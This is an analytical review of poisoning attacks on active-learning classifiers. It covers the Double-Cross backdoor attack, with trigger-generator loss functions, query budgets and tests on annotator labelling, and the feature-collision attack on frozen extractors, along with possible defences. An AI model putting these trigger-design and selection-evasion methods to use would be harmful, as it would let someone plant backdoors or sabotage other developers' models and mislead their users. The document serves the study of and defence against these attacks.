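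In the last row, the pattern has changed the prediction so much that the model gives the wrong label with high confidence, and the rule rejects the image again. The gray-box attacker can see this from the loss, which has risen to 60, and can adjust the generator. The black-box attacker sees only the label and can't tell that this has happened.

The margin loss depends only on the top two probabilities, so the generator needs to bring only one competing class's probability close to the target class's.

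### Why one trigger for every image

The loss has no term for how easily the model will learn the pattern. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues rely on repetition to teach it to the model. Once the generator is ready, the attacker puts the same pattern on every image in the submission.

After selection, the victim has a set of images that annotators have correctly labelled "Rottweiler". The dogs, poses and backgrounds vary, but every image contains the same pattern. Retraining raises the probability the model gives "Rottweiler" on these images, and the model can achieve this for all of them by treating the pattern as evidence for the label.

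The small margin probably helps here too, because images the model is less certain about count for more in training. Most classifiers train with cross-entropy loss, under which the upward push on the correct class's raw score is 1 minus its current probability. For the Rottweiler without a pattern, this is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. For the version that passes selection, it is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52, about 1.7 times as much.

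Noise tailored to single images can fool a finished model, but it would not work as a backdoor. Each image could still have a small margin and be selected, but the model would have no common pattern to associate with the label, and the attacker would have nothing to add to new images later.

The attacker can also use a brighter pattern in the images sent after retraining. Training images have to get past the annotators, but these later images may not face the same inspection. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found that brightening the pattern in them was an effective way to raise the success rate. They describe brightness with two multipliers, the train scale for submitted training images and the test scale for the later ones.

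### The ImageNet tests

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues ran their main tests as simulations on ImageNet, a collection of 1,282,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. They attacked ResNet50, a widely used image classifier with 76.13% accuracy on this dataset. They picked 12 target classes at random and used a stream with a margin threshold of 0.3. The attacker usually had one round of retraining to plant the backdoor. A separate test on Amazon SageMaker checked how human annotators labelled the images.

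This setting was harder for the attacker in one respect than ordinary clean-label poisoning, where poisoned images usually stay in the training set throughout and the model trains on them many times. Here, the model had already finished its original training, and it trained on each triggered image only once before the system discarded it.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report that more than 90% of triggered inputs received the attacker's label, with no loss of accuracy on normal inputs. This figure covers the gray-box and black-box versions together, so it does not show what the attacker gained from seeing the margin. The best brightness for the gray-box attack (the train scale) varied by class. It was 2 for Rottweilers, 3 for crayfish and 6 for recreational vehicles, so an attacker may need a much more visible pattern for some labels than for others.

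The researchers also compared the learned triggers with simple noise, using Rottweiler as the target. The gray-box trigger was harder to see than the noise and had a higher success rate. When they made the noise about as faint as a learned trigger, the noise still succeeded about 60% of the time. For this class at least, the generator improved on an attack that already worked fairly often.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues then varied the number of triggered images in gray-box attacks on the same class, with a train scale of 2.5. With no cap, 778 triggered images reached training. They call this a tiny fraction of the 1.2 million training images (it is about 0.06%), but all 778 were labeled "Rottweiler". An average ImageNet class has about 1,280 training images, so the triggered ones would make up more than a third of the images with that label. An attacker would need a large supply of Rottweiler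 pictures, and a developer who counted new labels by class might notice the increase.

Capping the number of images at 256 or 512 lowered the success rate, though the researchers still considered it reasonably high with 512. By the same estimate, 256 images would be about a sixth of those labelled "Rottweiler".

When the attacker added 256 images in each of two consecutive rounds, the success rate after the second round was higher than when the attacker added 512 images in one round, even though each image was still used for training only once. An attacker who can submit only a few images at a time may therefore do no worse than one who submits them all at once, provided that the victim keeps retraining and the trigger stays the same.

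Waiting could also make selection harder. As the model learns to associate the pattern with "Rottweiler", it should become more confident about Rottweilers that carry it, so their margins would grow and the rule might stop selecting them. This was not a problem in the two-round test, where the attacker still got 256 images into the second round. An attacker with access to the new confidence vectors could check for larger margins after each round and retrain the generator if necessary, but a new pattern would not benefit from what the model had learned about the old one.

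An attacker can also make up for a fainter trigger by waiting through more retraining. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested a low train scale of 3 with toy terriers as the target class and followed the attack for up to 14 rounds. The success rate eventually became high.

The victim's margin threshold also matters. With Rottweiler as the target, raising it let more triggered images into training. The researchers describe their setting of 0.3 as relatively conservative. A developer could lower it further to keep out more of the attacker's images, but would also lose genuine images that the model is uncertain about, which active learning is supposed to find.

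## Attacks that see only predicted labels and do not know the rule

The black-box version of Double-Cross keeps most of the gray-box attack. A generator again makes the patterns, the same kind of limit keeps them faint, and the attacker puts one pattern on every image in the submission. But an attacker who gets back only a predicted label, such as "Rottweiler", cannot calculate a margin, so they need another number in the loss that falls as images become more likely to be selected.

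### A penalty for correct labels

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues used the predicted label itself. The attacker sends each image with an acceptable pattern to the victim's model and records a penalty of 10 if the model still gives the target label, or 0 if it gives any other label. For a batch of images xᵢ with patterns tᵢ, the loss is:

L = Σ m(tᵢ) + (1/n) Σ 10 × [label(xᵢ + tᵢ) = target]

The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The visibility penalty m and the count n of images with acceptable patterns are the same as in the gray-box loss. The second term is therefore ten times the share of these images that the model still labels correctly. If it labels two of three patterned Rottweilers correctly and the third as a Dobermann, the term is 20/3, or about 6.7.

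The reasoning is that a model that mislabels an image is probably unsure about it, so an uncertainty rule will probably pick it. The model's mistake does not stop the poison from working, because the annotator supplies the training label and still sees a Rottweiler. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that the rule may also select an image that the model labels correctly but with very little confidence.

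The attacker searches for noise that causes errors, and such noise can make a model wrong but confident. Evasion attacks, which alter inputs so that an already trained model misclassifies them, use the same kind of search. An error is therefore weaker evidence of uncertainty here than it is for ordinary images, on which a good classifier makes fewer mistakes when its confidence is high.

Two invented confidence vectors show how the substitute can fail. Each is for a picture of a Rottweiler and lists the probabilities for Rottweiler, Dobermann and all other classes combined.

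The model gives the first picture probabilities of (0.05, 0.93, 0.02) and labels it a Dobermann, so the black-box loss is 0, the best possible value. But the margin is 0.88, so a rule that selects images with margins below 0.3 rejects it. An attacker using the gray-box loss would get 88 for this picture and know that something had gone wrong.

The second picture gets (0.45, 0.40, 0.15). The model correctly calls it a Rottweiler, so the black-box loss is 10, the worst possible value. But the margin is only 0.05, so the rule selects the picture. An attacker who relied on this label-only loss would keep the pattern that fails and try to improve on the one that works.

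### What the label leaves out

A predicted label shows which side of a decision boundary an image is on, but not how far it is from the boundary. Averaging over a batch recovers some of this information. Each image's penalty is all or nothing, but in a batch of 50, each newly mislabelled image lowers the loss by 0.2, so the attacker can see gradual progress. However, the loss reaches its minimum when the model mislabels every image, and by then many of them may be well past the boundary.

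Suppose there are only two classes, Rottweiler and Dobermann, and the attacker has five pictures of Rottweilers. Without a pattern, the model gives odds of between 4 to 1 and 16 to 1 for "Rottweiler". A weak pattern divides these odds by 9 on every picture, and a strong one divides them by 20. The rule again selects pictures with margins below 0.3.

| Odds without a pattern | Margin without a pattern | Label and margin, weak pattern | Label and margin, strong pattern |
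|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 0.60 | Dobermann, 0.38 | Dobermann, 0.67 |
| 6 to 1 | 0.71 | Dobermann, 0.20 | Dobermann, 0.54 |
| 8 to 1 | 0.78 | Dobermann, 0.06 | Dobermann, 0.43 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.82 | Rottweiler, 0.05 | Dobermann, 0.33 |
| 16 to 1 | 0.88 | Rottweiler, 0.28 | Dobermann, 0.11 |
| **Pictures selected** | **0 of 5** | **4 of 5** | **1 of 5** |
| **Black-box loss** | **10** | **4** | **0** |
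| **Gray-box loss** | **76** | **20** | **42** |

As the pattern gets stronger, the black-box loss falls from 4 to 0 and the number of selected pictures from 4 to 1. The gray-box loss more than doubles, so an attacker who could see the margins would go back to the weak pattern.

This kind of overshoot is less likely because the limit on the pattern's strength restricts how far it can push an image past the boundary, and because the generator gets no direct reward for making an error more confident once the model has mislabelled the image. The risk is greatest when the model's confidence varies widely across images in the target class. A pattern strong enough to change the label on the images the model recognises most confidently may then push those it recognises least confidently much too far.

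An attacker could also use the labels more fully than this loss does. After training the generator, they could try the pattern on an image at several strengths, find the strength at which the label changes, and submit the image at about that strength. This would take a few extra queries per image. The pattern would keep the same shape across images, so the model could still learn it, though the varying strength might make it harder to learn.

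An attacker with the model's parameters, like the one Zhi and colleagues assumed, can calculate the margin and avoids the problem altogether.

### The assumption that remains

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say the black-box attack does not rely on knowing the selection criterion. This is true of the criterion's formula, which does not appear in the loss. The attacker also has little need to know which uncertainty measure the victim uses, because near-ties usually score fairly well under all of them.

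The attacker still has to assume that the victim prefers uncertain samples, because otherwise the attacker would have no reason to want the model to mislabel anything.

The victim used margin sampling in every experiment, including the black-box tests. The attacker did not know this but always guessed the general type of rule correctly. The results therefore show how well the attack works when the attacker guesses the right type of rule without knowing the exact formula.

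### Results on CIFAR-10 and house numbers

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues ran the black-box attack on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, which contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. They targeted each of the ten classes in both datasets in turn. The attacker supplied new triggered images in each of the victim's 50 retraining rounds, but usually had only one round in the main ImageNet tests.

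On CIFAR-10, an average of 67.67% of triggered test images received the attacker's label, with a standard deviation of 12.06 percentage points between classes. On SVHN, the average was 48.14%, with a standard deviation of 8.02 points. Both averages are far above the roughly 10% expected by chance, so the backdoor worked on both datasets, but on SVHN it failed slightly more often than it succeeded. That might be good enough for a spammer who can send many versions of the same message, but not for someone who needs one particular image to get through.

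The researchers gave separate figures for six of the classes. The counts in the table cover all 50 rounds, so an ordinary image that the model trained on in every round counts 50 times.

| Dataset | Target class | Success rate | Triggered images | All images in the class | Triggered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Airplane | 84.94% | 1,760 | 250,000 | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deer | 67.63% | 972 | 250,000 | 0.4% |
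| CIFAR-10 | Truck | 70.69% | 500 | 250,000 | 0.2% |
| SVHN | 1 | 67.19% | 17,271 | 693,050 | 2.5% |
| SVHN | 2 | 53.28% | 13,593 | 529,250 | 2.6% |
| SVHN | 5 | 54.35% | 14,385 | 344,100 | 4.2% |

All three SVHN digits in the table did better than the SVHN average. The other seven must have averaged about 44%.

Getting more poison selected did not reliably produce a stronger backdoor. "Truck" had about half as many triggered images as "deer" but a slightly higher success rate. On SVHN, an average of 283 triggered images per round entered training, nearly 4% of the target class, compared with 28 on CIFAR-10, or about 0.6%. Yet the success rate on SVHN was almost 20 points lower. The model there trained on many triggered images but learned the association less well, so selection was evidently not what limited the attack.

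Some of the gap may come from tuning. The researchers chose the limits on the pattern's strength, and the scale for the training images, by trying combinations on one CIFAR-10 class, cats. They used the same settings for the other nine classes and for all of SVHN. They suggest that tuning each class separately might raise the success rates. They also found it harder to make effective triggers for small images than for the larger ones in ImageNet, which matches earlier work on adversarial noise.

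In a related test on CIFAR-10, they varied the size of the victim's model while keeping the generator settings from the black-box tests. They trained a new generator for each of four versions of ResNet, the same family of image classifiers as the ImageNet victim. The success rates were 81.99% for the 20-layer version, 73.26% for 32 layers, 64.43% for 44 and 78.44% for 56. The researchers concluded that model size had no major effect. The rates show no steady trend, but they differ by up to 17.6 points with no obvious cause. The number of triggered images doesn't explain the differences, since the 44-layer model trained on 134 and had a lower success rate than the 56-layer model, which trained on 105. Part of the variation may come from differences in the quality of the generators.

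Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues published no gray-box results for the ten-class tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, citing lack of space. We therefore can't tell from the averages of 67.67% and 48.14% how much the black-box attacker lost by not seeing the margin. We also can't attribute the gap between these averages and the success rate of over 90% on ImageNet to the attacker's knowledge, because the images, models, trigger scales and number of retraining rounds also differed.

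### Fewer queries, more visible triggers

In both versions of the attack, training a generator takes at most about 520,000 queries, or six days at one query per second. The actual number is lower because the attacker never sends the victim a pattern that is too strong. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say this saves thousands of queries early in training, when the generator has not yet learned to make faint patterns.

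The black-box loss uses only a yes or no from each query, even when the model chooses among 1,000 labels. The black-box attacker therefore probably needs more queries to make equally good patterns, although the shared ceiling does not show how many more.

The researchers also tested the black-box attack with fewer queries by stopping the generator's training early. The victim could often still learn the trigger, but it was easier to see. Some generators produced faint patterns after few queries, though this depended heavily on their starting conditions, which an attacker could not count on.

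An attacker with few queries can still train several generators briefly from different starting points and, judging by eye, keep the one with the faintest pattern. But each attempt uses up queries, and the rule won't necessarily select a faint pattern.

A query limit would make the attack riskier without necessarily stopping it, because an attacker who stops early to stay below the limit has to rely on annotators not noticing a stronger pattern. The researchers point out that each query looks like an ordinary request, but hundreds of thousands of pictures of the same breed of dog from one customer might stand out.

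### Human annotators on SageMaker

In the simulations, every triggered image that the rule selected automatically received its correct label. To test whether people would also label such images correctly, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues set up their own ResNet50 model on Amazon SageMaker in June 2020 and attacked it with triggered images from the ImageNet tests, some with gray-box patterns and some with black-box ones.

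All the triggered images passed SageMaker's selection test at its default margin threshold of 0.5. This adds little to the simulation results, because the attacker had designed the images against the same model and the simulations had used a stricter threshold of 0.3.

For the labelling test, the researchers prepared two sets of 500 images, one for each version of the attack. Each set had 100 images from each of five classes. Three were target classes (recreational vehicles, Rottweilers and crayfish), with 35 triggered and 65 clean images each. The other two, hummingbirds and great grey owls, had only clean images. Both sets used the same underlying photographs.

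SageMaker sent the images to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers saw one image at a time and chose one of the five classes or "unsure". Three workers labelled each image, and all 3,000 labels came back in less than an hour. The researchers followed SageMaker's guidelines and did not warn the workers about tampering.

Across both sets, 98.1% of the 210 triggered images received the label the attacker wanted, compared with 99.1% of clean images receiving the correct one. The remaining four triggered images were all crayfish marked "unsure".

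The classes were easy to tell apart. A worker who can see the outline of a dog can readily choose between Rottweiler, crayfish, hummingbird, owl and recreational vehicle. Telling a Rottweiler from a Dobermann through noise would be harder, and ImageNet contains many pairs of classes that are about as similar. The high score shows that the patterns left the main object recognisable, but it is weaker evidence of how workers would perform on labelling jobs that depend on fine detail.

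It is also unclear how many workers noticed the patterns. They had no way to report that an image looked odd, and someone who saw a strange texture on an obvious Rottweiler would still have chosen "Rottweiler". That is enough for the attacker to get the label, but it would not be enough at a company that asked its annotators to flag strange images.

The researchers did not retrain the model on the workers' labels. They reasoned that images that had planted a backdoor in the simulations would do so again if they were selected and given the same labels. This is a fair inference because 98.1% of the labels were correct, but the evidence for the whole attack combines two separate experiments.

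### Comparing the two versions

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues published results for both attackers on ImageNet. For the labelling test, they used the train scale (the multiplier for the pattern in training images) that had worked best for each class and version.

| Target class | Version | Train scale | Triggered images labelled correctly | Triggered images marked "unsure" | Clean images labelled correctly |
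|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational vehicle | Gray-box | 6 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Recreational vehicle | Black-box | 8 | 100% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Rottweiler | Gray-box | 2 | 100% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Rottweiler | Black-box | 3 | 100% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Crayfish | Gray-box | 3 | 97.1% | 2.9% | 100% |
| Crayfish | Black-box | 3 | 91.4% | 8.6% | 100% |

Annotators labelled the triggered images almost equally well in the gray-box and black-box versions. The only difference was on crayfish, where they were unsure about one of 35 gray-box images and three of 35 black-box images, a gap that could easily be chance. For vehicles and Rottweilers, they labelled every triggered image correctly in both versions and did slightly worse on some of the clean images.

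The black-box attack needed a higher scale than the gray-box attack for two of the three classes, including a 50% higher one for Rottweiler. These scales don't show whether an attacker without the margin needs a stronger pattern, because the scale multiplies a different pattern in each case, and the permitted norms before scaling run from 10 to 30. For example, a gray-box pattern with a norm of 25 would have a norm of 50 at a scale of 2, while a black-box pattern with a norm of 12 would have a norm of only 36 at a scale of 3. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attribute the larger scales that some classes need to the particular generator trained for that class.

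Even with equal norms, one pattern could be easier to see than another, because a viewer may miss a small change spread over the whole picture but notice the same total change in one corner. The table doesn't show which version is harder to see.

On Rottweilers, the gray-box trigger was both fainter and more successful than simple noise, while the black-box trigger was fainter but somewhat less successful. This is the study's clearest sign that access to the margin helps. It fits the way the label-only loss works, since a generator without information about how close an image is to the boundary will sometimes apply its limited strength in the wrong place. But the comparison covers only one class, and success rates varied so much between generators in the CIFAR-10 test that measuring the advantage would require several generators of each kind.

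A fairer test would make the two kinds of pattern equally visible, submit the same number of images with each, and count how many the rule selected. Comparing success rates after retraining would then show whether the selected images taught the model the trigger equally well.

Such a test would still not separate the value of knowing the rule from the value of seeing confidence vectors, though the attack's design suggests that the confidence vectors matter more here. A black-box attacker who learned that the victim used margin sampling would still have no margins to put in the loss. An attacker who saw confidence vectors instead could guess that the victim used a common uncertainty rule, calculate a margin for every image, and use the gray-box loss unchanged.

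## Attacks that rely on a known feature extractor instead of the rule

Müller and Böttinger's attacker knows the feature extractor but not the selection rule or the classifier that uses its features. The attacker works only with a copy of the extractor and never queries the victim's model.

Developers with few labels have good reason to use a public extractor, because they can freeze its parameters and train only the classifier. In *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models*, Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues (2024) ran active learning this way on DINOv2, a public image model, and reported that simple linear classifiers on its features come close to the best known accuracy. *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026) also uses frozen DINOv2 features. An attacker guessing the extractor may therefore have only a few likely candidates.

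### Moving every class to the same point

The attacker takes images from several classes, such as dogs, ships and horses, and alters each one slightly so that the extractor f gives them all nearly the same feature vector, μ. For each image xᵢ, they look for the change δᵢ that minimises

‖f(xᵢ + δᵢ) − μ‖ + β‖δᵢ‖

The first term measures how far the altered image's features are from μ. The second penalises large changes, which an annotator might notice, and β sets the balance between the two. The attacker has a copy of f, so they can do this on their own computer. Müller and Böttinger needed one to two minutes per sample without a graphics card, so 500 images would take less than a day.

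Researchers call this a feature collision. The original version, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes it, aimed only to make the model misclassify a single test image. The attacker moved training images of one class towards that image's features. Müller and Böttinger instead move images of all classes to one shared point, which need not resemble any real image.

They chose the zero vector for μ, in which every feature is 0. This made the search easier and worked better than a vector of ones or the average of the real features. They also argue that the classifier will be uncertain about images with such features because clean images rarely have them. Rarity alone doesn't guarantee this, since a classifier can be confident about inputs unlike anything it has seen. A likely reason for the uncertainty here is that a one-layer classifier normally computes its raw class scores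 as Wz + b, where z is the feature vector, W the weights and b a constant for each class. At z = 0 only b remains. If the constants are similar, as they probably are when the classes are balanced, the classifier gives every class about the same probability.

### Why the labels do not reduce the uncertainty

Labelling an ordinary uncertain image usually makes the model more confident about similar ones. With colliding images, the next label may contradict the last.

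Suppose annotators have labelled n images at μ, and nₖ of them belong to class k. The classifier has to return the same confidence vector for all n. Its training loss on them is −Σ nₖ ln pₖ, which is lowest when

pₖ = nₖ / n

With ten classes in equal numbers, every pₖ is 0.1 and the entropy is 2.30, the maximum for ten classes. Labelling another 50 images from each class leaves the entropy at 2.30. The poisoned images still in the pool have the same features, so they keep the highest possible score.

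Müller and Böttinger keep the classes balanced because, if every image at μ were a dog, the classifier would soon learn to predict "dog" there, and an uncertainty rule would stop selecting those images.

The conflicting labels also harm the model, even though they are all correct. The attack therefore doesn't depend on annotators making mistakes, whereas the 2014 attack by Miller and colleagues seemed to.

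Müller and Böttinger say that identical features with different labels will break any classifier trained on them. For a one-layer classifier, much of the harm may come from wasted labels. Each training sample changes the weights W in proportion to its feature vector, so a sample whose features are all exactly zero changes only the constants b and would teach the classifier almost nothing about which features indicate a dog. The paper doesn't compare the poisoned model with one trained on only the clean images from its training set, which would show how much of the damage came from wasted labels.

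Active learners can waste labels like this without an attacker. *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021) studied models that answer questions about images and found that active learning kept choosing examples the models could not learn from. Such examples made up 25–30% of the pool. When the researchers removed them, active learning needed fewer labels than random selection.

### Experiments on images and speech

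Müller and Böttinger tested the attack on two sets of photographs, STL-10 and CIFAR-10, and on recordings of ten spoken commands such as "left" and "yes". The extractor was ResNet50 for images and YAMNet, a public audio model, for speech. In each test, the learner started with 20 clean labelled samples and requested 500 more from a pool that contained 500 poisoned ones. It always picked the sample with the highest entropy.

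The last column of the table is the 20 starting samples plus the clean samples the learner selected. The random figures are the share of poisoned samples that Müller and Böttinger would expect the learner to pick if it chose at random.

| Dataset | Classifier layers | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Poisoned samples selected | Expected at random | Clean samples in final training set |
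|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 1 | 86.2% | 34.7% | 100% | 12.6% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 43.2% | 26.7% | 100% | 1.3% | 20 |
| Speech | 1 | 25.2% | 14.3% | 100% | 1.6% | 20 |
| STL-10 | 2 | 84.4% | 70.0% | 86.0% | 12.6% | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 42.8% | 34.1% | 83.2% | 1.3% | 104 |
| Speech | 2 | 26.3% | 14.1% | 99.8% | 1.6% | 21 |

The attack controlled selection in all six tests. With a one-layer classifier, the learner used all 500 of its labels on poisoned samples, even on CIFAR-10, where clean images outnumbered poisoned ones by more than 70 to 1.

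The damage varied much more. Accuracy fell by 51.5 percentage points on STL-10, the paper's headline result, but by between 8.7 and 16.5 points in the other five cases. Some of these models were already inaccurate without an attack, which limited how far their accuracy could fall. The speech classifiers were right only about a quarter of the time without an attack, and the attack brought them close to the 10% expected from guessing.

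A second layer seems to help on STL-10, where accuracy fell only to 70.0%. But the two-layer learner also selected 70 clean images, so it trained on 90 images in total, compared with 20 for the one-layer learner. That could explain much of the difference. On speech, where nearly all the poison got through, the two-layer learner selected just one clean sample, and its accuracy fell about as far as the one-layer learner's.

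Selection also seems to explain why such faint changes did so much damage. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked a linear classifier on a frozen extractor without active learning, adding poison equal to 3% of the training data. Accuracy fell by 29.54% when the poisoned images could look like anything, but one of the same attacks lowered it by only 2.50% when the images had to resemble clean ones. A three-stage method did more damage under the same restriction. In Müller and Böttinger's one-layer tests, the selection rule raised the poisoned share of the training set to 500 out of 520, or 96%. The two studies used different attacks, so the comparison is rough, but an attacker whose poison makes up nearly the whole training set doesn't need each sample to be very harmful.

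Müller and Böttinger simulated the annotators in these tests by giving every poisoned sample its original label. They published examples and judged them hard to tell from the originals, but they didn't run a labelling test like the one Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues ran on SageMaker.

### Does the attack work with any selection rule?

Müller and Böttinger's attack succeeded without using knowledge of the selection rule, but all of their experiments used entropy sampling, so they don't show whether the attack would work against other rules.

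The result should carry over to margin sampling and least confidence. Once the labels at μ are balanced, the classifier gives all classes equal probabilities, which is the most uncertain output under all three measures, so the attacker avoids cases where they disagree. This inference from the formulas is fairly safe as long as the early labels don't make the classifier confident at μ.

Other kinds of rule would probably respond very differently. The predictions below are also inferences, since Müller and Böttinger did not test these rules.

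**Random selection** does not use the features. At the expected rates in the table, 500 random picks would include about 63 poisoned images on STL-10, losing the learner about an eighth of its labels, but only six or seven on CIFAR-10. The classifier would still learn most of what it needed from the clean images, so the fall in accuracy should be much smaller.

A diversity rule could resist the attack even better. The simplest kind, which *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) calls farthest-first, picks the sample that is farthest from its nearest labelled sample. Suppose the 500 poisoned images are at a distance of 30 from every labelled image, while the clean ones are at most 12 from their nearest labelled image. The rule picks a poisoned image first. The other 499 are then perhaps 0.5 from a labelled image and drop to the bottom of the ranking, so the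 attack would use up one of the learner's labels.

The collisions in the experiments were close but not exact, so those distances would not be zero. The quantity the attacker minimises fell by a factor of about 600 on STL-10, but only about 50 on speech. A rule that had covered the clean data very thoroughly might eventually select poisoned samples again because of the small differences left between them.

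Cluster-based rules should also limit the loss, because the poisoned samples form one tight group. A rule that takes one sample per cluster would select about one poisoned sample per round. These could add up over many small rounds, especially if the rule favors dense regions. Gupte and colleagues describe one such rule, TypiClust, which selects typical samples from dense parts of each cluster.

The zero vector could even work against the attacker if the victim uses BADGE, another rule in the comparison. BADGE favours samples that would cause a large update to the classifier's final layer. In a one-layer classifier, a sample whose features are all zero causes no update to the weights, so BADGE would be unlikely to pick it. An attacker who knew that the victim used BADGE could choose a different μ.

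The closest experiment to these cases had no attacker. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) tested active learning on a pool of 1,000 clear handwritten digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Entropy sampling with a single model never got above 50% accuracy, while a rule that picked samples from sparsely populated parts of the feature space reached 70% with 240 labels. Entropy is high both when a model has seen too few similar samples, which more labels can fix, and when samples with similar features have different labels. A rule based on sparsity responds only to the first kind of uncertainty. Feature collisions deliberately create the second kind, so such a rule should stop selecting them once the model has trained on enough similar samples.

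Even a rule of that type can waste a batch on near-duplicates. BALD picks samples on which different plausible versions of the model disagree. In *BatchBALD* (2019), BALD needed 120 labels to reach 90% accuracy on handwritten digits, but 300 when the pool contained four repetitions of the data. BatchBALD, which considers the batch as a whole, needed 100 in both cases. Colliding images are also near-duplicates to the classifier. If they all score high at the start, a rule that takes the top scores without checking for overlap could fill its first batch with them.

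These cases suggest that the attack, much like the black-box version of Double-Cross, relies on an assumption about the type of rule instead of knowledge of the exact rule. An attacker who knew that the victim selected for diversity would spread the poisoned samples out instead of bringing them together.

### How much depends on the extractor

The attacker needs the right extractor, and probably the right version of it. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points out that two images that are close in one extractor's feature space can be far apart in another's. Cinà and colleagues consider feature collisions impractical for an attacker who doesn't know the extractor's details. An attacker with several candidate extractors could try to make images that collide in all of them, which *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* mentions as a way to attack many systems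 at once.

Some extractors may also be harder to manipulate than ResNet50, which dates from 2016. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images knowing only the frozen extractor each one used. They altered images at test time rather than poisoning training data. Their attack fooled a detector built on CLIP, a public model trained on images and text, 100% of the time, and one built on Swin, another public image model, 99% of the time. It fooled a detector built on DINOv2 56% of the time, and even an attacker with full access managed only 62%. These figures don't predict how well feature collisions would work on DINOv2, because moving many images to a single point is a different task from crossing one decision boundary. But they give some reason not to assume that the ResNet50 results apply to it.

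### Retraining the extractor

Müller and Böttinger report that unfreezing the extractor and training it together with the classifier completely removed the effect of the attack, though they give no accuracy figures for this defence.

The attack works only while the feature extractor f gives the poisoned images the same features. If f can change, training pushes it to separate images with different labels, so the poisoned images no longer collide. Their labels are all correct, so images that were useless to the frozen system become ordinary training examples. A developer who unfreezes the extractor after an attack may therefore get some use out of the labels they paid for.

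Retraining the feature extractor requires many labels. ResNet50 has more than 25 million trainable parameters, while the learner in these experiments ended with 520 labelled samples. Training the whole network on so few could make it memorise them and do badly on new images. The developer would have to wait for more labels, and Müller and Böttinger note that the attacker can add poison freely until then. Retraining also takes far more computing than training a small classifier, and it loses much of the convenience of a frozen extractor. Müller and Böttinger concluded that active learning on frozen features still needed a better defence.

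A developer could instead start with an extractor that someone else has already fine-tuned to withstand small, deliberate changes to images, such as the versions of CLIP and DINOv2 described in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025). An attacker would probably need more visible changes to make images collide in such a model, but the paper did not test the models against this attack.

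Checking the pool for collisions would take even less work, because the developer has already computed the features. Hundreds of images that look different but have almost the same feature vector should stand out, particularly if that vector is close to zero. The developer could then send only one image from each such group to the annotators. An attacker might respond by using many collision points with a few images at each, so the check would need to be tested against an attacker who expects it.

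Defences that look for suspicious labels seem less promising against feature-collision attacks, because the labels are true and the poison can make up almost the whole training set. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) uses the poisoned classifier itself to re-evaluate the training samples. This method missed few poisoned samples when they made up 10% of the data, but the tests included attacks with false labels.

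### Sabotage is easier to notice than a backdoor

Feature collision makes the model less accurate overall. The attacker can't choose which inputs the model will misclassify or what labels they will get, so the attack suits someone who wants to sabotage a competitor or waste its labelling budget. It would not help an advertiser who wants to get one particular banned image past a filter.

The fall in accuracy also makes the attack easier to detect than a backdoor like the one Zhi and colleagues planted. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals poisoning that lowers accuracy.

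A developer at the start of a project may still miss the signs, because a new problem has no known accuracy to compare with. Someone who expects 86% accuracy on STL-10 will notice 35%, but a team new to a speech task might attribute 14% to a hard task and too few labels, and would naturally pay for more labels. If the pool still contained poisoned samples, an entropy rule would send those to the annotators first.

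## What happens when the attacker assumes the wrong rule

An attacker who doesn't know the selection rule may tune samples for entropy when the victim ranks by margin, or for uncertainty when the victim selects for diversity. How much this mistake weakens the attack depends on the number of classes, which rules the attacker confused, and whether a sample must pass a fixed threshold or outrank others in a pool.

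### Two classes

With only two classes, least confidence, margin and entropy always agree, and the formulas show why. Let p be the larger of the two probabilities, so that p is at least 0.5 and the other probability is 1 − p. The scores are then:

- least confidence: 1 − p
- margin, subtracted from 1: 1 − (p − (1 − p)) = 2(1 − p)
- entropy: −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The margin score is twice the least-confidence score. The slope of the entropy is ln((1 − p)/p), which is negative whenever p is above 0.5. All three scores therefore fall as p rises, so they rank any set of samples in the same order.

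Thresholds also convert between rules. A rule that keeps every sample with a margin below 0.3 keeps those with p below 0.65. A least-confidence rule with a threshold of 0.35 would keep the same samples, as would an entropy rule with a threshold of about 0.647.

### Three or more classes

With a third class, the rules can rank inputs differently, because p no longer determines the other probabilities. Each of the three inputs below ranks first under a different rule.

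| Confidence vector | Margin | Least confidence | Entropy | Rule that ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.74 | Margin |
| (0.42, 0.39, 0.19) | 0.03 | 0.58 | 1.05 | Least confidence |
| (0.45, 0.28, 0.27) | 0.17 | 0.55 | 1.07 | Entropy |

If the victim could label only one sample, an attacker who submitted the best sample for the wrong rule would gain nothing. But the size of the mistake varies. The second and third inputs score almost the same on entropy and least confidence, while the first scores much lower on entropy.

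Entropy is the safest score for the attacker to maximize, because it peaks only when all classes are equally probable, and equal probabilities maximize uncertainty under all three rules. Aiming for a zero margin is much less reliable, since a tie between two classes can leave the entropy as low as 0.69.

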